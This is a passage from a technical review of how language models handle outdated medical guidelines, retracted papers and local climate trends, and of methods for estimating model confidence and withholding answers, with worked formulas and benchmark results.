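| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 chose the outdated option about ten times as often as either of the wrong ones. For the much smaller Llama model, the ratio was less than four to one. The question design may explain part of this preference, because an old recommendation often differs from the new one in a single detail, which makes it more convincing than an invented answer. Still, a model that lacked the relevant knowledge would have spread its errors more evenly.

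GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-5 mostly because it answered fewer questions. It responded "I don't know" to more than a third of them. When it did pick a recommendation, it chose the current one 83% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5. This doesn't make GPT-4o the better model, because GPT-5 answered more of the hard questions.

Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually and roughly linearly with the year of the newer guideline, beginning well before the training cutoff. If the cutoff were the main problem, accuracy should stay level for older guidelines and drop sharply for those issued after it. On questions from 16,501 Cochrane reviews, Vladika and colleagues found lower average scores for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Both groups suggest that newer findings appear less often in training text, which fits the counts from Dolma. This is the most plausible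 explanation, but it has not been demonstrated, because neither group varied the amount of text on a topic to see whether accuracy changed.

Models that favour old advice still did badly on questions about the past. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in each question so that the older recommendation became the right answer, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model. They suggest that models may forget historical knowledge during training. But GPT-5 wrongly offered older recommendations as current in 15% of cases, so it can hardly have forgotten those. A better explanation for much of the result is that models store both versions but connect them only loosely to dates, so they give one when the question calls for the other.

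A further experiment supports this reading. For guidelines with exactly two versions, Guan and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with each recommendation "on or before" every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that dated both versions correctly would reject the new recommendation until the year of the revision and accept it afterwards, with the reverse for the old one. GPT-5 placed the switch correctly in 3.6% of cases and answered inconsistently in 78%. The test is strict, because each case needs 54 answers and a few stray ones can spoil the pattern. The sample is also small, since the percentages imply only 55 cases. Even so, GPT-5 got only about two right, and the three smaller models got none.

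Searching for the guideline seems an obvious cure. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two systems that let a model look up medical literature by itself, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The scores without search in this comparison are higher than those above, so only the differences within it are informative:

| Model and search system | Correct on current guidelines | Correct on historical guidelines |
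|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Search helped most with historical questions, where GPT-5 gained 14 points with ToolUniverse. On questions about current guidelines, the effect of search ranged from a gain of 5.6 points to a loss of 3.2. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the system had found the right guideline, but a general web search added conflicting documents, and the model answered wrongly.

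OpenAI has since released successors to all three of its models in these tests, the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 series. Newer models do better but still mishandle revisions, even when given the evidence. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol text from the revised guideline. The model recognised the change in 98% of cases but carried it over completely in only 78%.

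### Agreeing with old and new advice: DriftMedQA

In TempoMed-Bench, a model chooses between two recommendations. In conversation, a user is more likely to mention only one and ask whether it is right. Wu and colleagues tested this with DriftMedQA, a set of 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025. For each one, they wrote a contradictory "outdated" version, for instance by raising the blood sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes or changing "may consider" to "should recommend".

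A language model then wrote short patient stories around each recommendation. One story was neutral, and the other ten added a social or psychological factor, such as a patient who has already diagnosed himself. The 195 pairs, with two versions per pair and 11 stories per version, made 4,290 scenarios. In each scenario, the tested model had to endorse or reject the advice.

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but also approved 60.5% of the outdated advice, rejecting only 39.5%. Wu and colleagues average the two success rates into a score, which for GPT-4o is 0.65. This was the highest of the seven models, but a program that approved everything would score 0.5. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B approved advice even more often, endorsing 92% of the current advice and rejecting 28% of the outdated advice.

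Ministral-8B, a small French model, rejected 80% of the outdated advice, more than any other model. But its overall score was no higher than the third-best model's 0.60, so it could have endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice. Because it rejected most advice of both kinds, its high rejection rate for outdated advice is weak evidence of good judgment.

To measure contradictions directly, Wu and colleagues count how often a model approves of both versions in a pair:

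$$\text{conflict ratio} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the model endorses both versions}}{\text{pairs in which it endorses at least one}}$$

Ministral-8B had the lowest ratio, 0.34. GPT-4o's must be above 0.5, because it approved of 90% of one list and 60.5% of its opposite, so it must have approved of both versions in at least 50.5% of the pairs (0.90 + 0.605 − 1 = 0.505). Larger models did not reliably contradict themselves less than smaller ones from the same family.

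The big weakness of DriftMedQA is that no medical body ever issued most of its "outdated" advice, so a model that endorses this invented advice cannot be repeating old guidelines. The test shows that models tend to approve of plausible advice and overlook small changes in it. This matters for outdated answers because a patient may well arrive with advice from an old leaflet, but the test doesn't measure what models retain from training.

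Vladika and colleagues found 512 questions on which a Cochrane review had changed its verdict, such as whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2011 review called for better trials, but a 2019 review found that the drugs may help a little. They asked eight models whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and between 32% and 41% of the models' answers matched the outdated verdict.

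Random guessing among three labels would match the outdated verdict a third of the time, so those percentages are less alarming than they sound. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, while Llama 3.3 70B matched the new ones clearly better. The experiment shows that the models did poorly on these questions, but it is only weak evidence that their answers came from old reviews. The decline by year is stronger evidence.

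Wu and colleagues also tried two remedies. First, they used retrieval to add the two best-matching entries from a collection of the 195 current recommendations to the prompt. The right entry was among them 92% of the time. Second, they used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model's weights to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. They continued this training until the model sorted every pair of recommendations correctly, then tested it on the patient stories.

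Retrieval made all the models more likely to endorse current advice, but it made Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B worse at rejecting outdated advice. With retrieval, Llama-3-8B's conflict ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.70. Preference training alone lowered it only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.43, but combining preference training with retrieval lowered it to 0.26. The combination lowered Ministral-8B's ratio from 0.34 to 0.10.

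The combined result is less encouraging than it looks because Wu and colleagues trained and tested on the same 195 pairs in different settings. The models learned particular corrections, so the next guideline revision would require new pairs. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for training on contrasts between real old and revised guidance. One example is the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan, which European urologists suggested considering in 2024 and dropped from their 2025 guideline after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer. Real pairs avoid the problem of invented advice, but someone still has to collect them after every revision.

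### Retracted articles

Retracted articles are an extreme case of text without an end date. Their titles and abstracts keep circulating unchanged in databases, news stories and blog posts, while the retraction notice is usually a short, separate document. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether models can identify retracted articles. He gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023, chosen because they had drawn the most attention on social media.

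GPT-OSS-120B identified 18% of the retracted articles as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16%, and a version of DeepSeek R1 12%. The models described the rest as not retracted. They would probably identify less famous retractions even less often.

All three models recognised the same 14 retracted articles, where chance would predict fewer than one, so lucky guessing does not explain the correct answers. The models also rarely claimed a retraction for articles from eight journals that had not been retracted. They did so in about one usable answer in 900 when they had the full text, and even less often when they had only the title and abstract. But they often gave wrong reasons for real retractions. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper to data fabrication and problems with reproducing the results. According to the journal's notice, the paper had misdescribed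 its materials, measurements and data processing.

The wording of the prompt may have led the test to underestimate how many retractions the models could recognise. Thelwall asked them to answer "from its title and abstract", and many replied that the provided text gave no sign of a retraction, as if the task were to search the text for one. The gap between the retractions and the models' cutoffs may also have been shorter than he intended. He allowed at least nine months, but the news test by Pęzik and colleagues puts the effective cutoff of GPT-OSS-120B in September 2023, the last month his list covers. The shorter gap can't be the whole explanation, since this model recognised the most retractions. Thelwall suggests that models may store news of a retraction in a way that a prompt with the title and abstract does not retrieve.

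A developer who learns of a retraction might try to remove the claim from the model's weights, a process called unlearning. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried this with 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, worded differently, then trained a model to forget the answers to one set and tested it on both. The accuracy of OLMo 3 7B fell from 88% to 45% on the set used for training, but only from 85% to 78% on the other, so the model could still answer most questions about the claims when they were worded differently.

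Another method worked better on Llama 3 8B, cutting accuracy on the two sets to 33% and 13%. But the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 65% to 51%, and it also lost valid findings from papers that the retracted ones had cited. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress particular wordings.

### Local climate and recent warming

Many climate questions have a number for a particular place as their answer, so they test a kind of memory that questions about guidelines don't. In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked 17 model configurations without search access for the average July temperature between 1991 and 2020 at 15,395 points on land. They asked each question ten times, averaged the answers and compared the averages with ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather.

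GPT-5 did best, with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 3.49 °C, and most other models had errors between 3 and 6 °C. The maps got the general pattern right, with hot deserts and cool mountains. GPT-5's error was 1.9 °C below 500 metres, where about 60% of the points lie, but exceeded 11 °C above 2,500 metres. When Kuznetsov and colleagues gave only coordinates, without place names, errors rose by 27% on average, presumably because people write about the weather in named places such as Kathmandu rather than at coordinates. A model specially trained on climate texts did worst, with an error of 10.2 °C.

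GPT-5's temperature answers were 0.9 °C too warm on average, while GPT-OSS-120B's were 0.6 °C too cold. If the models were recalling the cooler climate of earlier decades, both should have been too cold. However, errors this large could easily mask a shift of a few tenths of a degree from one thirty-year average to the next.

The models fail more clearly at estimating change over time. Kuznetsov and colleagues asked them how much July temperatures had risen between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C over all land points, close to the 1.05 °C in ERA5. But its answers for individual places had almost no correlation with the actual changes there, and a smaller model from the French company Mistral gave roughly 0.8 °C nearly everywhere.

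Many articles state how much the world has warmed, but few outside the scientific literature give the trend for a particular town. The models did not work out local trends from scattered descriptions of the same place in different decades. Someone who asks how much summers have warmed in their region is therefore likely to get a figure close to the global average, even if the region has warmed half as much or twice as much.

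## How a model's confidence is estimated and used to withhold answers

A model that answers a question about warming in one town with the global average gives no sign that it lacks local knowledge. Developers can estimate the model's confidence separately and withhold answers that score too low. They can base the estimate on word probabilities, percentages the model states, repeated answers to the same question, or the model's internal activations.

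### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A model gives a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that it writes. The cheapest estimate uses only those numbers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, average them over the set A of tokens in the answer:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y<sub>t</sub> is a token and y<sub><t</sub> is everything the model wrote before it. If a model writes "tuberculosis" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.98, the average is 0.80, but the probability of the whole word is the product, about 0.61. The average is higher because the end of the word is easy to predict from its beginning.

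Both figures measure confidence in a particular wording, so a model that divides its probability between "tuberculosis" and "TB" appears to have low confidence even though the two answers mean the same thing. Reasoning before answering can make confidence appear too high, because the model has usually reached an answer before it writes the final version and is almost certain of those tokens. In a test by Damani and colleagues, answer probabilities had a calibration error of 0.36, although they ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72.

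Stated confidence needs no access to probabilities. The user gives the model its question and answer, asks how likely the answer is to be correct, and divides the reply by 100. A variant called P(True) asks whether the answer is true or false and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use this formula:

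$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

If "True" has a probability of 0.45 and "False" 0.15, confidence is 0.75. The remaining 0.40 belongs to other words and drops out.

Stated confidence depends heavily on how the model is asked for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, to pick one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and to choose between answering and passing. The rank correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 means they ranked the answers in identical order, so the formats do not appear to measure the same thing.

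About 87% of the confidence scores were 90 or higher. In 27% of those cases, the model declined to answer when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. A model with a 90% chance of being right should answer, since it would gain 0.7 points on average. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights give near-maximum confidence scores more than 90% of the time.

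Larger models' reported confidence changes less with the wording of the prompt, but it still changes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for their confidence in the same fixed answers using equivalent prompts, such as one requesting the probability of being wrong instead of right. For between 4% and 9% of answers, the reported confidence crossed an 80% threshold when the wording changed. A system that withholds answers below 80% would therefore give some answers under one wording and withhold them under another.

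### Agreement among sampled answers

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Sampling methods put the question to the model K more times and count how many of the new answers y<sub>k</sub> match the original answer a:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[y_k \text{ matches } a]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The method works with any chatbot, but it multiplies the computation needed, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

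Adding a second company's model doesn't fully solve the problem. In a smaller comparison, Ding found that GPT models and at least the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread across different meanings. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe the procedure. A language model first checks whether each pair of answers entail each other, meaning that each must be true if the other is. Answers that do so form one group. The method then adds up the probabilities in each group to get p<sub>k</sub> and calculates the entropy:

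$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can stand in for p<sub>k</sub>. Suppose a model answers "Which infectious disease kills the most people worldwide?" ten times:

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | "Tuberculosis" (3), "TB" (2), "It is tuberculosis" (1) | 0.6 |
| COVID-19 | "COVID-19" (2), "COVID" (1) | 0.3 |
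| Malaria | "Malaria" (1) | 0.1 |

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

Counting each different wording as a separate answer would give 1.70, so almost half of the apparent uncertainty came from phrasing alone. With ten samples, the score ranges from zero, when all the answers have the same meaning, to 2.30, when every answer has a different meaning. Ten identical answers score zero even if they are all outdated.

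Entropy is calculated for the whole question, so every answer to it gets the same score. "Tuberculosis" and "malaria" both get 0.90 here, although the model gave one six times as often as the other. Entropy is not a probability, so a developer who wants to withhold answers below 75% confidence must first convert it into a success rate, using past questions with known answers. Grouping numerical answers by meaning can also be arbitrary, and the result depends on whether "1.13 million deaths" and "about 1.1 million deaths" are grouped together.

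### Probes and conformal prediction

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes while processing text. To build one, a developer collects answers, labels them right or wrong, and records the activations h behind each. Training then finds weights w and a constant b so that the following formula predicts the labels as well as possible:

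$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A trained probe adds almost no computation to each answer, but training one requires labelled examples and access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models rarely have. Developers also need to refit the probe when the model changes.

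A probe may learn little more than which kinds of question the model tends to answer badly. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its sampled answers would disagree unusually often. For factual questions, the probes became informative on average about 7% of the way through the model's layers. But in 9 of 11 cases, the probe at that depth did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question. The probe at the best layer beat this classifier in all 11 cases, though picking the best of 21 depths favours the probe.

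Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed success rate. The developer takes n questions with known answers and calculates s<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer to question i. To limit failures to a share α, the developer sorts these scores and finds the cutoff:

$$q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest score}$$

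For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer whose confidence is at least 1 − q. With 99 past questions and α = 0.1, the cutoff q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the system keeps answers with at least 25% confidence. In the example above, it returns tuberculosis and COVID-19 and drops malaria.

At least 90% of such sets will contain the right answer, provided that new questions resemble the past ones. This guarantee is an average across all questions, so the sets may miss the right answer much more often on one topic. It also no longer holds if the right answers change after the developer has calculated the cutoff. Even a set that contains the right answer may not tell the reader much if it lists six diseases.

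### Scoring the claims in a long answer

A single score for a long answer can hide one bad sentence among several good ones. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a method that splits an answer into separate claims and compares each claim a with N other sampled answers:

$$C(a) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_n \text{ contradicts } a]$$

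Suppose a model writes, "Measles spreads through the air. Without immunity, each case infects 12 to 18 others. One vaccine dose protects 99% of people." None of ten further answers contradicts the first claim, one contradicts the second, and eight contradict the third by giving a figure of 93%. The claims therefore score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. The separate scores show that the vaccine figure is unsupported, which their average of 0.7 would hide.

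Comparing a claim with the model's other answers works only if those answers discuss the same point. If one answer adds that WHO expects to eradicate measles by 2031 and no other answer mentions eradication, nothing contradicts the invented claim, so it scores 1.0. Checking each claim against a document avoids this problem.

Meyer and colleagues tried such a check on 100 claims about 20 people. DeepSeek Flash wrote the claims and gave a confidence for each, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared them with Wikipedia without seeing the confidence figures. Claude reported 20 contradictions, but a manual review showed that 15 of them were not contradictions. After the review, 83 claims were supported, 5 contradicted the article, and 12 lacked enough evidence either way.

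Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, a modest gap based on only five errors. Meyer and colleagues left the 12 undecided claims out of this comparison, so it doesn't show whether stated confidence falls for unsupported statements.

### When to abstain

A system that can estimate its chance of being right still needs a rule for when to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

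$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only if the probability p that the answer is correct is greater than the confidence threshold t. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating t in the instructions of widely used tests. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (although the paper prints 2), and 9 at 90%.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to set the threshold from the relative harm of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer about a vaccine does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. But the rule assumes calibrated confidence. Suppose the threshold is 75%, which corresponds to gaining one point for a right answer and losing three for a wrong one. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time would answer and lose 0.2 points per question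 on average.

Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate, but the system then answers fewer questions. Researchers call the share of questions answered coverage (c) and the error rate among those answers risk (r). With N questions, of which the system answers the set A, and with e<sub>i</sub> equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

$$c = \frac{|A|}{N}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} e_i$$

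A model that withholds answers should be judged on both its coverage, meaning the share of questions it answers, and its accuracy on those questions. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer mistakes, but the second gives far more right answers. The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison of how well the models abstain requires equal coverage.

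In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B, after further training for accuracy and with a probe as the confidence estimate, answered 92% of trivia questions with an error rate of 12%. Raising the confidence threshold reduced the share of questions answered to 74% and the error rate to 6%. Per 100 questions, the higher threshold avoided about 7 wrong answers but also withheld about 12 right ones. It is worth using only if the harm from a wrong answer is nearly twice the benefit of a right one.

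The quality of the confidence estimate determines how many right answers are withheld. Zhang and colleagues used different estimates to withhold the same number of answers across three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the withheld answers, 59% were wrong when they used token probabilities, compared with 85% when they used semantic entropy.

### Training for honest confidence

Ordinary tests set the confidence threshold for answering at zero. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this grading. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

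Damani and colleagues change the reward instead. During training, their model gives an answer and a confidence q. It earns a point if the answer is right, minus a Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between q and the outcome. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest reward by stating the true probability. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

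Other scoring rules that reward honest confidence don't necessarily reward giving the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average if the model states 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns zero, which is better. Under the Brier penalty, the first answer earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, and the deliberately wrong one still earns zero.

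Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
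| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After right-or-wrong training, the model's calibration error equaled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, as one would expect from a model that always states 100% confidence. The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the calibration error relative to the base model, but the remaining error of 0.21 is still large. A developer could not assume that a model trained this way on general questions would be well calibrated on epidemiology.

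Training can also reward abstention. TruthRL, a method that Zhang and colleagues tested, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a set reward for abstaining. Changing that reward from −0.5 to 0.5 should raise the confidence threshold for answering from 25% to 75%. But in eight of nine combinations of model and test, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. A developer who uses a separate confidence estimate can adjust that share without retraining the model.

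Zhang and colleagues also found that training a model only for accuracy and using a probe to withhold its lowest-confidence answers gave an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL at equal coverage. The average was lower only because of Qwen3-8B, one of the three models tested. TruthRL did slightly better on the other two, so the stronger argument for estimating confidence separately is that it gives more control over when answers are withheld.

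### How the methods compare

The 2026 evaluations disagree about which method works best. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions, while Matta and colleagues gave a Qwen model with 30 billion weights 1,500 difficult factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods, using trivia, arithmetic and programming tasks. Their AUROC scores for telling right answers from wrong ones include:

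| Model and questions | Token probability | Stated confidence | P(True) | Agreement among samples | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, trivia | – | 0.956 | 0.920 | 0.765 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, trivia | – | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.790 | – |
| Qwen 30B, SimpleQA | – | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, trivia | 0.847 | 0.731 | 0.858 | 0.757 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trivia | 0.618 | 0.604 | 0.523 | 0.814 | 0.769 |

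The results disagree partly because the set-ups differed. Meyer and colleagues drew only three extra answers, so agreement could take four values and many answers tied. Matta and colleagues drew 16, but their model's stated confidence was almost always close to complete certainty, so it was of little use for ranking answers. The first two models also made only nine and eight errors, too few for a precise comparison. Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they had to ask for a number for P(True).

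For the last two models, the agreement column shows Deg, a method based on the similarity between pairs of sampled answers. Ou and colleagues rank Deg and a similar method, EigV, best overall. That ranking is a poor guide to any particular use, because P(True), in which a model judges its own answers, beat Deg by ten points on Qwen3-4B but was barely better than chance on Llama 3.2 1B. Ou and colleagues suggest that this kind of self-judgment works better as models become more capable.

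A less useful method can have a lower calibration error. Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals for 842 questions, on which adjusted stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, probes 0.050 and sampling agreement 0.070. The models were right 28% of the time, and stated confidence had a low error because it stayed close to that average. The order was reversed under the Brier score, which also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence scored 0.171, probes 0.152 and agreement 0.147, where lower is better. Assigning 28% to every answer would have scored 0.202.

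Comparisons between models can also mislead, because calibration error depends partly on accuracy. If two models always state 100% confidence and are right 60% and 90% of the time, their calibration errors are 0.40 and 0.10, although their confidence is equally uninformative. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove this effect in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* by, for example, comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. In these comparisons, the model that had looked better calibrated was often worse calibrated than the other.

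These results also apply mainly to single questions. Lin and colleagues found that in tasks where a model takes many steps and uses tools, its stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

Every comparison also depends on its answer key. Meyer and colleagues checked each apparent error by hand, regraded seven correct answers that automatic grading had marked wrong, and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. Measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Claude. Without these changes, correct answers given with high confidence would have counted as overconfidence.

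Meyer and colleagues state that their results do not cover claims whose truth changes over time.

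## Whether confidence estimates detect outdated answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives every answer 90% confidence. For 900 of the questions the right answer has never changed, and the model gets 95% of them right. For the other 100 the answer has changed at some point, and the model gets 45% right:

$$\frac{900 \times 0.95 + 100 \times 0.45}{1000} = \frac{855 + 45}{1000} = 0.90$$

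The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is 45 percentage points too high on the changed facts. These make up a tenth of the questions but account for 55 of the 100 errors. Recalibrating the model to match its overall accuracy would not help, because its confidence already matches it.

Standard tests of confidence tend to miss outdated answers because researchers often remove questions whose answers change. *Shared Doubt* (2026), for example, used a language model to filter out questions such as "who is the prime minister of japan", since the answer key might be out of date. If such questions stay in, old keys can penalize current answers. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of the questions in six popular test sets have answers that change. One key still gives Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics,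 so in 2025 it would have marked the right answer, Milan, as an error.

Outdated medical advice can be especially hard to spot. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* notes that a model may support an old cancer treatment with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. Asking the model to justify its answer is therefore a weak check on whether the advice is current.

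### Looking for changed facts inside a model

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested directly whether a model's confidence indicates that a fact has changed. They collected 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. For each, they took the full list of holders, with exact dates, from Wikidata, a public database. They wrote 3,511 questions about particular years between 2010 and 2026, such as who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026.

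They put these questions to six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. A question counts as changed for a given model if the person holding the post in the year asked about took over after that model's cutoff. For Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022, a question about a club's coach in 2014 is unchanged, while one about the same club's coach in 2026 may be changed.

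Elbadry and colleagues then measured how well various scores separated changed questions from unchanged ones. They tested token probabilities, semantic entropy and probes trained for other purposes, all of which estimate confidence or correctness, and added a probe trained on the change labels themselves:

| Method | Mean AUROC | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.52 | 0.47–0.55 |
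| Token entropy | 0.53 | 0.47–0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.53 | 0.47–0.60 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.57 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on change labels | 0.89 | 0.83–0.95 |

These scores come from questions about years after each model's cutoff. Without that restriction, a probe can do well from the year alone, since the answer to a question about 2014 can't have changed. The restriction lowered the change probe's AUROC by 0.07 on average.

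On the questions Elbadry and colleagues tested, ordinary confidence scores did not separate changed facts from unchanged ones. A probe did, but it is less clear what it detected. The experiment therefore does not establish their broader conclusion that models encode whether a fact has changed separately from correctness and uncertainty, and that methods based on correctness and uncertainty are "blind to drift by construction".

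### Why entropy failed despite a difference in averages

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so higher values mean less confidence. It averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for answers naming a former holder, and 2.93 for answers naming nobody on the list of holders. The models were less confident in outdated answers than in correct ones, so an AUROC close to chance is surprising.

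The AUROC compares changed questions with unchanged ones, regardless of the model's answers, and the models got most of the unchanged ones wrong too. Across the full set of questions, each model got between 8% and 24% of its classified answers about unchanged facts right. When a small model can't correctly name the coach of a minor football club, its entropy is probably high whether or not the club has changed coach since the cutoff. Both groups consist mostly of uncertain wrong answers, which hides the difference between confident correct answers and somewhat less confident outdated ones. The proportions may differ in the questions used for the AUROC, but the same problem applies there.

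Entropy detects outdated answers better than chance, but it is a poor safety check. When Elbadry and colleagues flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy, they missed 55% of the outdated answers on average, ranging from 37% for Llama 3.1 to 72% for Qwen 2.5. Flagging a fifth of answers at random would have missed 80%. Similarly, 31% of the outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if entropy were uninformative.

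The 55% figure also leaves out the plainest kind of outdated answer, one that was still right at the training cutoff. It covers only people who had left their positions before the cutoff, such as Thomas Tuchel, whom Llama 2 named as the Paris coach in 2026 although he had left before September 2022. Elbadry and colleagues put answers that were still right at the cutoff, such as Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, in a different category and give no entropy results for them.

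### What the change probe could detect

A model's weights can't contain the result of an election held after its training data ends, so a probe that flags such changes must be using something other than the result.

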